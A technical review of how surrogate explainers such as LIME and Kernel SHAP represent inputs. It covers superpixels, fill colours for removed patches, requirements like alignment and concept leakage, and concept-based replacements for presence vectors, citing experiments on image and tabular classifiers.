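# Concept-level, learned and generative input representations for surrogate explanations

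## What is an interpretable representation, and why replace presence vectors?

A surrogate explanation uses a simple model, called the surrogate, to imitate a complicated model near a single input. The complicated model might label photographs or screen loan applications, and it is called a black box because the person who wants the explanation may see only its inputs and outputs. The explainer feeds it many altered copies of the input, records the outputs, and fits the surrogate to the results. The surrogate is small enough to read, usually a linear equation or a short decision tree, and its coefficients or branches are the explanation.

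An image classifier takes in three colour values for each pixel, and a text classifier often takes in lists of numbers called word embeddings. A reader learns little from a surrogate's weight on the blue value of one pixel, so the surrogate uses a second description of the input, in units a person can understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called this an interpretable representation and used it to build LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method in the field. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025. LIME's default representation is a presence vector, a list with one entry per word or image patch, where 1 means the unit is kept and 0 means it is removed.

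### How LIME builds an explanation

*Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) uses a photograph of a husky against snow, which an image classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. Suppose someone wants to know which parts of the picture that probability depends on.

LIME first chooses the units, which are words in a text and superpixels in a picture. Superpixels are patches of adjacent, similar pixels grouped by a segmentation algorithm. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats every pixel as a point in five dimensions (three for colour, two for position) and clusters the points around dense spots. Sokol and Flach cut the husky photograph into 11 superpixels, so its presence vector x′ has 11 entries, all ones.

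LIME then generates altered vectors, each written z′. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) mathematically analyses the default version for images, in which each entry of z′ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the neighbourhood consists of 1,000 such vectors. An image with 11 patches has only 2,048 possible vectors, but one with 100 patches, a more usual number, has about 10³⁰, so the sample covers only a tiny fraction of them.

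LIME turns each vector back into a picture z. It keeps a patch's original pixels where the entry is 1 and applies a removal operation where it is 0. The 2016 paper describes greying the patch out, while the software by default fills it with the patch's mean colour. The black-box model then returns f(z), its probability of "Eskimo dog" for the altered picture.

Pictures close to the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight

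π(z′) = exp(−D² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25 by default,

where D is the cosine distance between z′ and the vector of ones. That distance works out as 1 minus the square root of the share of patches kept, so the weight depends only on how many patches are gone and never on which ones. A picture that has lost half its patches counts about half as much as the intact one. A picture that has lost ten of eleven counts about a fiftieth as much.

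Finally LIME fits the surrogate g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z₁′ + w₂z₂′ + …, choosing the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z′) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the sampled vectors, and Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used Ω to cap the number of nonzero coefficients, whereas the default image software uses ridge regression, which only shrinks them slightly. The reader usually sees the five patches with the largest positive coefficients highlighted on the picture.

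Garreau and Mardaoui proved that these coefficients settle on fixed values with enough samples. For a very large ν, the coefficient of patch j equals the model's average output over pictures that keep the patch, minus its average output over pictures that have lost it. The second average therefore comes from pictures in which something else fills the patch.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which runs the same kind of regression on presence vectors but drops the penalty Ω and replaces the closeness weights with (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]. Here d is the number of units, k is the number kept, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from d. With these weights, the coefficients become Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is a weighted average of what that player adds to the groups it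 could join.

### The forward map and the backward map

LIME uses two maps, which are named separately here because proposals for replacing presence vectors differ in which map they change. The forward map rₓ takes an input to its representation, so rₓ(x) = x′. The backward map, written hₓ in Lundberg and Lee's notation, takes a representation to an input, so z = hₓ(z′). The subscript x shows that both maps are specific to a single input. For example, the husky's 11 patches are not defined for another photograph.

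In this notation, the surrogate has to achieve g(z′) ≈ f(hₓ(z′)). The black-box model receives only hₓ(z′), not z′ itself. If hₓ produces strange pictures, the surrogate will learn how the model behaves on them, and it may fit that behaviour very well. A good fit on the sampled neighbourhood is therefore no evidence that the neighbourhood was sensible.

For words and image patches, hₓ maps each vector to exactly one input once the fill colour is fixed. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *bLIMEy*, a framework for assembling surrogate explainers from separate parts, that tables lack this property. LIME divides each numeric column into ranges, by default four with boundaries at the quartiles, and sets an entry to 1 if a value falls in the same range as the value being explained, and to 0 otherwise. If a column for grams of sugar per 100 g is cut at 40 and 80, and the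 food being explained falls between the two, then a food with 70 g gets a 1. Foods with 5 g and 95 g both get a 0, so the 0 isn't enough to tell them apart.

LIME picks a range at random and then draws a number inside it from a truncated normal distribution, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes. The same presence vector can therefore stand for quite different rows, which adds a source of randomness to the explanation. For tables, Sokol and colleagues propose drawing altered rows first and applying only the forward map to them, so that hₓ isn't needed. The sampling method must then itself keep the altered rows close to the original. Sampling raw pixels wouldn't work for images in the same way, because it would give noise.

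### Patches that match nothing a person would name

Presence vectors suit text well because readers know what a word is, and a text classifier can usually process a sentence with a word missing. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic, so anyone reading the list of words can see what is wrong with the model. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

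Superpixels offer no such assurance. Quickshift groups pixels by colour and position, without information about objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which presents a tool that lets users draw the regions by hand, lists the cases where this works poorly: noisy pictures, objects partly hidden by others, and busy patterns such as zebra stripes.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, measured the mismatch on blood-smear images. They took 85 cells that a network had correctly classified as infected with malaria, marked by hand the area that indicated infection in each, and compared it with the patch LIME ranked highest. They scored the match with the Jaccard coefficient, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Default quickshift reached 0.52, the lowest of the methods they tried, and the Compact-Watershed algorithm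 reached 0.98. The 0.98 is optimistic because they had tuned the methods to maximise this score. But tuning also raised quickshift to 0.89 with the same classifier. The hand-marked areas show what a person considers relevant, so matching them is evidence of meaningfulness and only indirectly of what the network used.

Scanned documents are a harder case because their units are paragraphs, tables and margins. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier's decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, using quickshift patches and, separately, boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. They ran LIME repeatedly on each page, and the rank correlation of the regions between runs was 0.43 with quickshift and 0.93 with text boxes. The surrogate's R², the share of the model's variation that it reproduces, rose from 0.39 with quickshift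 to 0.56 with text boxes.

Much of the gain in stability probably comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate, rather than from using meaningful units. Telnoff and colleagues also tried a plain four-by-four grid, drawn with no regard to the text, and it scored 0.98 on rank correlation and 0.51 on R². When they filled the space around the text boxes with cells from a much finer grid, the correlation dropped to 0.62. The boxes did better than the plain grid on a different test, which restores regions to a masked page in order of importance and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence returns. The boxes scored 0.76, the grid 0.59 and quickshift 0.08.

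Ribeiro and colleagues recognized from the start that better segmentation has a limit. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", even a list of well-drawn patches cannot express the tone, because it belongs to the whole picture.

### What happens when a patch is "removed"

An image classifier requires a full grid of pixels, and most models for tables require a value in every column, so part of an input can't simply be left out. It has to be replaced with something else, and the replacement has its own effect on the model's output.

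*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when patches unrelated to the tumour are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. The errors consistently favour that class, a distortion known as missingness bias. A surrogate fitted to these outputs would give credit to irrelevant patches because blacking them out pushes the prediction towards "healthy".

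The opposite failure occurs when the replacement is so similar to the original that it removes nothing. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula implies that a patch can strongly affect the model's output and still get a coefficient near zero if its replacement looks like it. LIME's default is prone to this because it replaces each patch with its mean colour, which for a patch of snow is the colour of snow.

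Sokol and Flach tested how much this matters in practice. They took square images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, resized them to 256 by 256 pixels, and segmented them into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels. The black-box model was Inception v3, a widely used image network. They compared eleven strategies for colouring the hidden patches: six fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink), the mean colour of each patch, and four random schemes, which differed in whether the patches shared a colour and in how often it was redrawn. For each image, they increased the number of hidden patches one at a time from zero to all of them, with 100 random selections at each step. They recorded the squared difference between the model's probability for its original top class before and after the patches were hidden.

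Ten of the eleven strategies gave almost identical curves. Mean colour produced clearly smaller differences, so the model could still recognise much of what LIME treats as removed. The gap widened as the number of patches grew, because small patches tend to be uniform in colour and filling each with its own average changes the image little.

The husky shows the effect in a single picture. With all but one of the 11 patches hidden, the probability of "Eskimo dog" depends heavily on the paint:

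| What fills the ten hidden patches | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden (original picture) | 84% |
| Mean colour of each patch | 78% |
| A random colour for each patch | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

The last three rows differ only in hₓ. The picture, patches, model and presence vector are the same. Filling ten patches with mean colour lowers the class probability by 6 percentage points, which leaves the surrogate almost no drop to divide among them. Filling them with black lowers it by 69 points. Random colours fall in between because the borders between differently coloured patches still trace the dog's outline.

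This does not settle whether black is the right choice. Sokol and Flach advise against mean colour, but they warn that their results may not carry over to other models and image sets. A large drop in probability may also occur either because the information has gone or because big black shapes themselves distort the model's output, as they did with the tumour classifier. The squared difference does not distinguish between these causes. The husky with one visible patch is also an extreme case that has little influence under LIME's default weights, although the wider experiment covers every level of hiding.

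Sokol and Flach also use these results to question LIME's most famous demonstration. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students named snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did. Sokol and Flach argue that if the software replaces snow with an off-white colour, its explanations can hardly show the snow's effect. This is a fair worry about the default settings but a less convincing criticism of the original result, since the 2016 paper describes grey patches and the students did find the snow.

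Choosing a better fill colour will not always help. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tried eight fixed fill rules, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of the neighbouring patches, on a picture that the model classified as "band-aid". The band-aid did not rank as the most important patch under any of the eight, though the model's gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in each pixel) suggested that it mattered. This single picture was chosen to make the point, so it is weak evidence of how often fills fail, but it does show that a fill can fail by matching the colour of what it hides or by leaving a telltale shape.

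Researchers have proposed three kinds of replacement. Concept-based methods change the forward map so that each entry records something a person can name, such as an object or a topic. Any backward map must then remove that object or topic instead of a patch. Learned representations change both maps, typically with one network that compresses an input into a short code and another that turns altered codes back into inputs. Generative filling changes only the backward map. It keeps the same patches but uses a generative model to fill the removed ones with plausible content, where LIME would use a flat colour, as in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

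## What should an interpretable representation satisfy?

In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers have built surrogate explainers first and only afterwards asked what question they answer. Users can have different questions about the same model. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how successful applicants differed, while a regulator may want to know whether the model discriminates. On one prediction from Adult, a standard table of census records, default LIME and Kernel SHAP gave conflicting explanations, and a user had no way to tell which was better.

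Representations need stated requirements for the same reason. Some proposed requirements come from work on surrogate explainers, and others from work on neural networks that make predictions from named concepts.

### Recommendations for surrogate explainers

A representation has to drop detail to be readable. Sokol and Flach ask that it drop only detail that is irrelevant to the prediction. For tabular data, they propose checking this by grouping inputs that have the same representation and measuring how much the model's outputs vary within each group. LIME's default treatment of tabular data can fail this check. Suppose a model refuses loans to people on low incomes and approves everyone else. When LIME explains the decision for someone in the middle income range, it represents both low and high earners as 0, so the surrogate can only fit an average of refusals and approvals for that group.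 This happens even if the range boundaries are exactly where the model's decision changes. Sokol and Flach want designers to set such criteria in advance, because different boundaries can produce opposite explanations of the same prediction.

The removal operation has to hide a unit without pushing the model towards some class. The occlusion experiment showed that filling with the mean colour often hides too little. Even a fill that works well on average can fail on a particular picture. For example, white would hide very little of a snowy background. The backward map should also give a single input for each code, which LIME's does not do for tables.

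The surrogate also has to suit the units. A linear surrogate adds up one effect per unit, so it misrepresents a model in which units act jointly. Sokol and Flach derive the coefficients of a linear surrogate with two yes-or-no units and no intercept. For a model that outputs 1 when both units are present and 0 otherwise, their formula gives each unit a coefficient of 1/3 if the sample has four inputs with both units, four with only the first and four with only the second. If the sample has eight inputs with only the second unit instead of four, the coefficients become 0.4 and 0.2. The first unit then looks twice as important, although the model treats the two identically. A small decision tree would reproduce this model exactly, and Sokol and Flach recommend trees and rule lists as surrogates, especially for tabular data.

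Finally, they recommend involving the audience. A reader could, for example, merge scattered patches of background into a single unit. Sokol and Flach admit that this is hard to scale up without a concrete application in mind.

### Fidelity, diversity and grounding

A network can also learn its units from data, and the designer then has to say what would make them good ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built classifiers of the form

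f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x),

where hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input and θᵢ(x) is its weight. The weights may differ between inputs, but training penalizes them for changing quickly. Such a model explains itself and needs no surrogate. The function h still does the work of a forward map, so the requirements on it carry over.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for interpretable concepts. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. They enforce this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses the input into concept values and then rebuilds the input from them. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe an input, and they encourage this by penalizing the network for using many concepts at once. Grounding means that a person can understand each concept immediately, so they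 show the training examples that activate each concept most strongly.

Fidelity in this sense compares the concepts with the input, whereas faithfulness compares the explanation with the model's behaviour. One could reconstruct every photograph perfectly from the concepts and still get a surrogate that predicts the model's outputs badly.

Grounding is the weakest of the three, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it more subjective. Nothing in their training encourages concepts to be nameable, so the reader has to guess what each one means from the examples. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for the diagonal strokes found in 7s. On small colour photographs, the concepts mostly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes.

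Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, measured all three requirements. Their image classifier uses about five features per class, and each feature counts for the class, against it or not at all. They measured fidelity by classification accuracy, and diversity by how much the five features respond to different places in the image. They measured grounding with two scores. The first is how closely each feature follows human-labelled attributes, such as wing colour. The second is how much a prediction depends on its single most important feature, because a feature that determines the class alone is probably detecting the class itself.

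On photographs of 200 bird species, Norrenbrock and colleagues' model reached 85.9% accuracy, against 86.7% for an ordinary network. Diversity rose from 52% to 78%, and the match with labelled attributes rose from 1.0 to 2.2. But the two grounding scores did not always improve together. Restricting the weights to three values cut the dependence on the top feature from 47% to 30% but lowered the attribute match from 3.1 to 2.2. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments with people can measure whether readers understand the features.

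### Alignment and the name-transfer game

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) conclude in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a representation is interpretable only to a particular reader. For example, "intraepithelial" may be an essential concept for a doctor and gibberish to a patient. They make this precise with a game in which the reader has named concepts, such as colour and shape, and the machine has unnamed variables. The reader gets a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the world, and a display of the machine's variables. If turning the colour knob changes one of the variables in a way the reader can follow, the reader can name that variable "colour".

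Their formal version of a successful game is alignment. Each machine variable Mⱼ must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, Nⱼ),

where G is a single one of the reader's concepts and Nⱼ is independent noise. This imposes two conditions. As long as G stays fixed, changes to other concepts must leave Mⱼ alone. And as G increases, the average value of Mⱼ must move in only one direction. Several variables may follow the same concept, since the reader can trace them all back to it.

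Marconato and colleagues prove that the condition about other concepts is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment is stricter because it adds the condition on direction. For example, suppose a variable depends only on an object's size, but has the value 0.7 for small objects, 0.1 for medium ones and 0.9 for large ones. The variable is disentangled, but a reader who changed the object's size would struggle to see that the variable meant size.

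*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar demand that is easier to test. If the reader thinks an enlarged apple scores higher on "size", the model's size score must also rise, by any amount. A tester who can't adjust a concept directly can ask the reader to rank pairs of existing examples and count how often the model's scores reverse the reader's order. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a simpler standard for text, requiring that a domain expert with enough context be able to tell whether the concept is present.

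The name-transfer game covers only part of what a surrogate explainer needs. In the game, the reader changes a concept in the world, and the forward map carries that change into the representation. LIME works in the other direction, from the representation to the input. A variable can track the presence of a dog perfectly even if switching it off also removes half the sofa. Alignment also doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, and Marconato and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate matter.

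### Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept variable carries information that its name does not cover. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of a white shape on a black background. A network learns to encode the shape and its size from full labels for both. A second model uses only those variables to predict whether the shape is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. It should do no better than chance, but it can, so the variables must also contain information about position. An explanation that credited the result to "size" would therefore be misleading.

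They measure leakage as the gain in average log-likelihood from the best predictor that ignores the concept variables to the best one that uses them. They prove that this gain is zero when the variables contain no information about the excluded properties, so an aligned representation cannot leak.

A model can predict concepts accurately and still have leakage, which means its final stage relies on extra information hidden in the fractional concept values. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts. Two of their models, trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, scored 100% on both concepts and labels. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model still matched the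 best accuracy its final stage could reach with true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short because of leakage.

Parisini and colleagues score this for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)),

where c is the true concept, ĉ the learned one and y the label. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty in the label. A positive score means the learned concept reveals more about the label than the real concept does. Across eight data settings, the score's correlation with the loss of accuracy after such replacements ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is a useful warning but no substitute for the replacement test. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, offer another information-based measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

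The two groups disagree somewhat about the cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues blame, among other things, codes that can carry more information than the concept needs, such as a fraction that stands for a yes-or-no concept. Marconato and colleagues think the underlying cause is a failure to separate relevant properties from irrelevant ones. Parisini and colleagues avoid leakage altogether by training the two stages separately and rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 in between. LIME's entries are already 0 or 1, but its backward map can still leak information, as it did when the husky's patches were filled with random colours.

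### Concepts that account for the whole output

Even perfectly aligned concepts can leave out what drives a prediction. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require that the output depend only on concepts the reader shares. If a model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change the prediction. They also require that the model combine concepts in ways the reader can follow, which rules out a rule with a thousand conditions.

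Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of an incomplete list of concepts. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts cannot express. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade will then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

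The designer of a new model can prevent this by routing the whole prediction through the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues report language models of this kind that perform as well as opaque ones, and they argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. A surrogate explainer can't do this, because the black-box model already exists and may depend on things that readers have no words for. The explainer can only test whether its list of concepts is complete. Barbiero and colleagues propose a measure that compares the model's gradients with those of the concepts, but someone who sees only inputs and outputs would have to estimate the gradients from many small changes to the input.

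### The requirements side by side

The middle column gives the kind of explicit criterion that Sokol and Flach call for.

| Requirement | How to test it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps relevant information | Measure how much outputs vary among inputs with the same code, or rebuild the input from the code | Model and data |
| Removal hides the unit and adds no bias | Try several replacements and compare the model's outputs | Model |
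| One input per code | Convert the same code twice and compare the results | Data |
| Surrogate suits the units | Change the sample or the type of surrogate and see whether the explanation changes | Model |
| Diversity | Measure how far units correlate or respond to the same places | Data |
| Few units, simply combined | Ask readers to work out the prediction from the explanation | Reader |
| Grounding | Ask experts whether a unit is present and measure their agreement | Reader |
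| Alignment | Change one of the reader's concepts at a time and record which variables move, and in which direction | Reader |
| No leakage | Try to predict excluded properties from the concept values | Data |
| Completeness | Hold the concepts fixed, change everything else and see whether the output moves | Model |
| Fit to the audience | Let the intended readers correct the units, then test them on their own task | Reader |

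Short texts come close to passing with words as units. For images and tables, several rows pull against each other.

### Coarse units lose information

A shorter list of units is easier to read but carries less information. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that their model's accuracy rose as they allowed it more features. When they restricted an ordinary, already trained network to about five features per class, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.7% on the bird photographs and from 76.1% to 58.0% on ImageNet. Their own model kept 85.9% and 74.3% because they retrained its features to fit the restriction. A surrogate explainer is in the same position as the network that was not retrained, because it has to describe the black-box model as it is.

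They found one exception, a version of the bird photographs in which each species has a typical background in the training set but not in the test set. Fewer features gave higher accuracy on this version because the model could learn less about the backgrounds. This helps in building a classifier but not in explaining one, because the explanation needs a unit for the background if the black-box model uses it.

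A representation should be sufficient and minimal, meaning that it holds all the information about the quantity of interest and nothing else. This is a better target than keeping everything. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes both terms from information theory. Named concepts make this target hard to reach. If the list of concepts omits something that affects the output, the concept variables can either leave it out, which lowers accuracy, or encode it under another concept's name, which is leakage.

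### Units fitted to one reader resist automation

Software can run most tests concerning the model and the data, but tests concerning the reader need people or their labels. Generic labels from crowd workers or online collections are cheaper, but they may use a familiar name for something with a different meaning. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) identifies alignment as a major challenge for concepts learned without labels.

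Marconato and colleagues estimate how many labelled examples a reader must supply to match a machine's variables to the reader's own ℓ yes-or-no concepts. Matching may take up to 2^ℓ examples if the variables mix those concepts together, but the number grows only in proportion to ℓ if the variables are already aligned with them. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples compared with on the order of ten. They suggest training on generic labels first and then adjusting the result with a few labels from the actual reader. This should work if the generic labels already contain most of what that reader cares about.

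Features can be named automatically with partial success. Norrenbrock and colleagues named their bird features using CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Among attributes of one type, such as wing colours, CLIP's choice had an average rank of 2.7 in the true order, against 7.3 for a random choice. Among all attributes, the average ranks were 43 and 157. CLIP was therefore fairly good at picking the right colour for a wing, but much less reliable at identifying that the feature concerned wing colour. The candidate names also came from the data set's list, which may not match the vocabulary of the person reading the explanation.

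### Overlapping concepts cannot be switched independently

Words and patches cover separate parts of an input, so LIME can remove any combination of them, but concepts often overlap. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a concept as a set of statements paired with all the objects that satisfy them. Under this definition, adding a statement gives a narrower concept inside the broader one, as "dog" is inside "animal". If LIME had an entry for each of these two concepts and switched both on or off at random, a quarter of its codes would describe a picture that contains a dog but no animal.

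Leaving out the impossible codes makes the entries correlated, which makes it hard to separate their effects with a linear surrogate. Sokol and Flach raise a similar objection to an older method that fits a linear model to overlapping rules.

Causal links between concepts are a problem even when every combination of their values is possible. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a metal object whose colour changes with its temperature. A reader who imagines the object cooling expects the colour to change too. If the representation has independent entries for temperature and colour, switching the temperature entry leaves the colour unchanged, even if each entry by itself matches the reader's concept.

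One remedy is to put linked concepts in a block and switch them together. Marconato and colleagues allow this if the reader can still follow the changes, which works for the coordinates of a position but not for a block that mixes nose shape with sky colour. Grouping makes the explanation coarser, because the surrogate can no longer separate the effects of concepts within a block. Where independent switching is impossible, Sokol and Flach suggest using self-contained groups of inputs, such as the leaves of a decision tree. This avoids contradictory codes, but the explanation is no longer a simple list of one effect per concept. The remaining option is to let a change in one concept carry over to the others, as it would in the world, which requires someone to supply the causal links.

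## How can human concepts take the place of superpixels and words?

Researchers have fitted surrogates to named concepts, such as "dog" or "exciting plot", in two ways. Some collect many real pictures, leave them unchanged, have a detector score each one for every concept, and fit the surrogate to the scores. This requires only a forward map, from pictures to concept scores. Others follow LIME more closely and switch concepts off in the input. They need a backward map that can turn "the same picture without the dog" into pixels, which is much harder to build. But their explanations are based on changes they made themselves, which is safer when concepts tend to occur together.

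### Scoring concepts in existing pictures

*InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) fitted surrogates to scores. It explained Q2L, a network that lists every kind of object it finds in a photograph, on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection with 20 classes such as "sofa" and "bicycle". Its representation has 584 named concepts. A segmentation model related to CLIP converts image segments and phrases into vectors, so that the vectors for a segment showing a wheel and for the word "wheel" point in similar directions.

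To score a photograph for "wheel", the software cuts it into segments and computes the cosine similarity between each segment's vector and the vector for the word. The score is the highest similarity that any segment reaches, or zero if none is positive. Each photograph thus becomes a list of 584 numbers. Huang and colleagues then fit one linear surrogate per class by minimising

BCE(surrogate's prediction, Q2L's prediction) + λ(|w₁| + … + |w₅₈₄|), with λ = 0.0001.

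BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicting the wrong probability. The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful concepts towards zero, and the remaining weights are the explanation. For the class "person", the concepts with the largest weights were trouser (1.2), hair (1.1) and helmet (0.95).

Q2L never has to process a picture with grey holes, and the explanation requires no access to its internals. But the explanation covers a class rather than a single picture. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, object that methods of this kind give a steering wheel the same importance in every picture of a car, even when no steering wheel is visible. Multiplying each weight by the picture's own score would partly fix this, although the weight would still come from the whole collection.

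The surrogates also imitate Q2L unevenly. Huang and colleagues compare the two by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. For "dog", the surrogate scored 90.7% and Q2L 99.9%. For "sofa", the surrogate was 17 points behind. For "sheep", it scored 96.3% against Q2L's 95.3%. This higher score is also a mismatch, because the surrogate can only outscore Q2L by ranking some pictures differently.

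Huang and colleagues wanted better classifiers as well as explanations, so their tool lets users raise or lower the weight of a concept and refit the surrogate. In a worked scenario, a user raised the "sofa" score from 60% to 67% in 14 rounds. Such tuning can make the surrogate a worse explanation. For example, if Q2L relies on bookcases to find televisions, a user who lowers the weight on "bookcase" hides that reliance.

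That example comes from their own results, where the surrogate for "tv monitor" gave "crt screen" a weight of 0.165, less than "bookcase" or "shop", and ranked "television stand" only thirteenth. Q2L may treat bookcases as a clue. Or televisions may often stand in rooms with bookcases, and the surrogate may have picked up this pattern in the photographs. It is hard to tell which from scores on existing pictures.

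### Why correlated concepts mislead

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder et al., 2019) illustrates the same problem with cars and bicycles. Suppose the two often appear together in a collection of street photographs, but a classifier recognises bicycles without using the cars. Editing the cars out would leave its output for "bicycle" almost unchanged. Yet that output is higher on average for pictures with cars, because those pictures contain more bicycles, so a method that only compares pictures with and without cars will overstate the cars' effect on the classifier.

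They define the causal effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is a picture and E is an average over pictures. The term do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the picture and leaves everything else alone. Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that happen not to, and the difference would include the effect of whatever usually comes with it.

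Goyal and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, a method for detecting concepts in a network's internal activations, gave colour a score of 1.0. When the researchers balanced the colours across the two classes, the TCAV score was also zero.

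A surrogate fitted to concept scores can go wrong in the same way as TCAV, which is not itself a surrogate method. Suppose a network outputs 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, there are equal numbers of each, and 90% of green bars but only 10% of red bars are vertical. If the representation has an entry only for colour, the surrogate's coefficient for green is 0.8, even though colour has no effect on the network's output.

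Adding an entry for orientation removes the error if the detector is perfect, because the few red vertical bars and green horizontal bars are enough to bring the colour coefficient down to zero. But if the detector gets the orientation right only 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to colour, an ordinary least-squares fit gives colour a coefficient of 0.67 and orientation only 0.28. Colour now predicts the bar's true orientation better than the detector does, so it gets most of the weight even though the network uses only orientation.

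Cosine similarity to a phrase is an imperfect way to detect a concept, and even a list of 584 concepts can omit something that a model uses. Either problem could explain the weight on "bookcase". A longer list helps with omissions but not with detection errors.

Measuring a concept's causal effect requires changing the picture, which can be difficult. To measure how much "male" matters to a classifier of doctors, one would ideally replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximated these changes with a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, trained on the classifier's own training data. They note that their definition assumes one concept can change while all the others stay fixed, which fails when concepts exclude one another. They also note that a generator trained on correlated data can reproduce the correlation, for example by drawing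 cars when someone asks for a bicycle.

### Masking whole objects

*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) takes a step towards linking concepts to individual images by measuring how much the regions that match a concept overlap with the regions that matter to the decision. A more direct way to test a concept is to cover it up and see how the model's output changes.

Early concept-based explanations still depended on superpixels. Li and colleagues cut many pictures of one class into superpixels of three sizes, grouped the segments that the network represented in similar ways, and treated each group as a concept. The groups had no names, and a basketball player's jersey could still be split into two pieces. The method did handle joint effects better. A guitar's strings are of little use to a classifier without the guitar's body, so Li and colleagues computed Shapley values for each segment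 together with its neighbours, which included both adjacent segments and segments with similar content.

In 2023, Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which produces better outlines of the objects in a photograph, without the user specifying what to look for. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used these outlines in place of superpixels.

So far this is LIME with better patches, but Sun and colleagues also changed the surrogate. They wanted Shapley values based on 50,000 samples, and running the original network that often took more than 24 hours for one picture. For each picture they therefore trained a cheap substitute, which they call a per-input equivalent:

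f′(b) = f_fc(h(b)).

Here f_fc is a frozen copy of the network's last layer. The new part, h, maps the presence vector b to that layer's input features. They trained h on a small sample of masked pictures and the network's outputs for them, then computed the Shapley values from f′. A reader sees only the objects with the highest values, not f′ itself.

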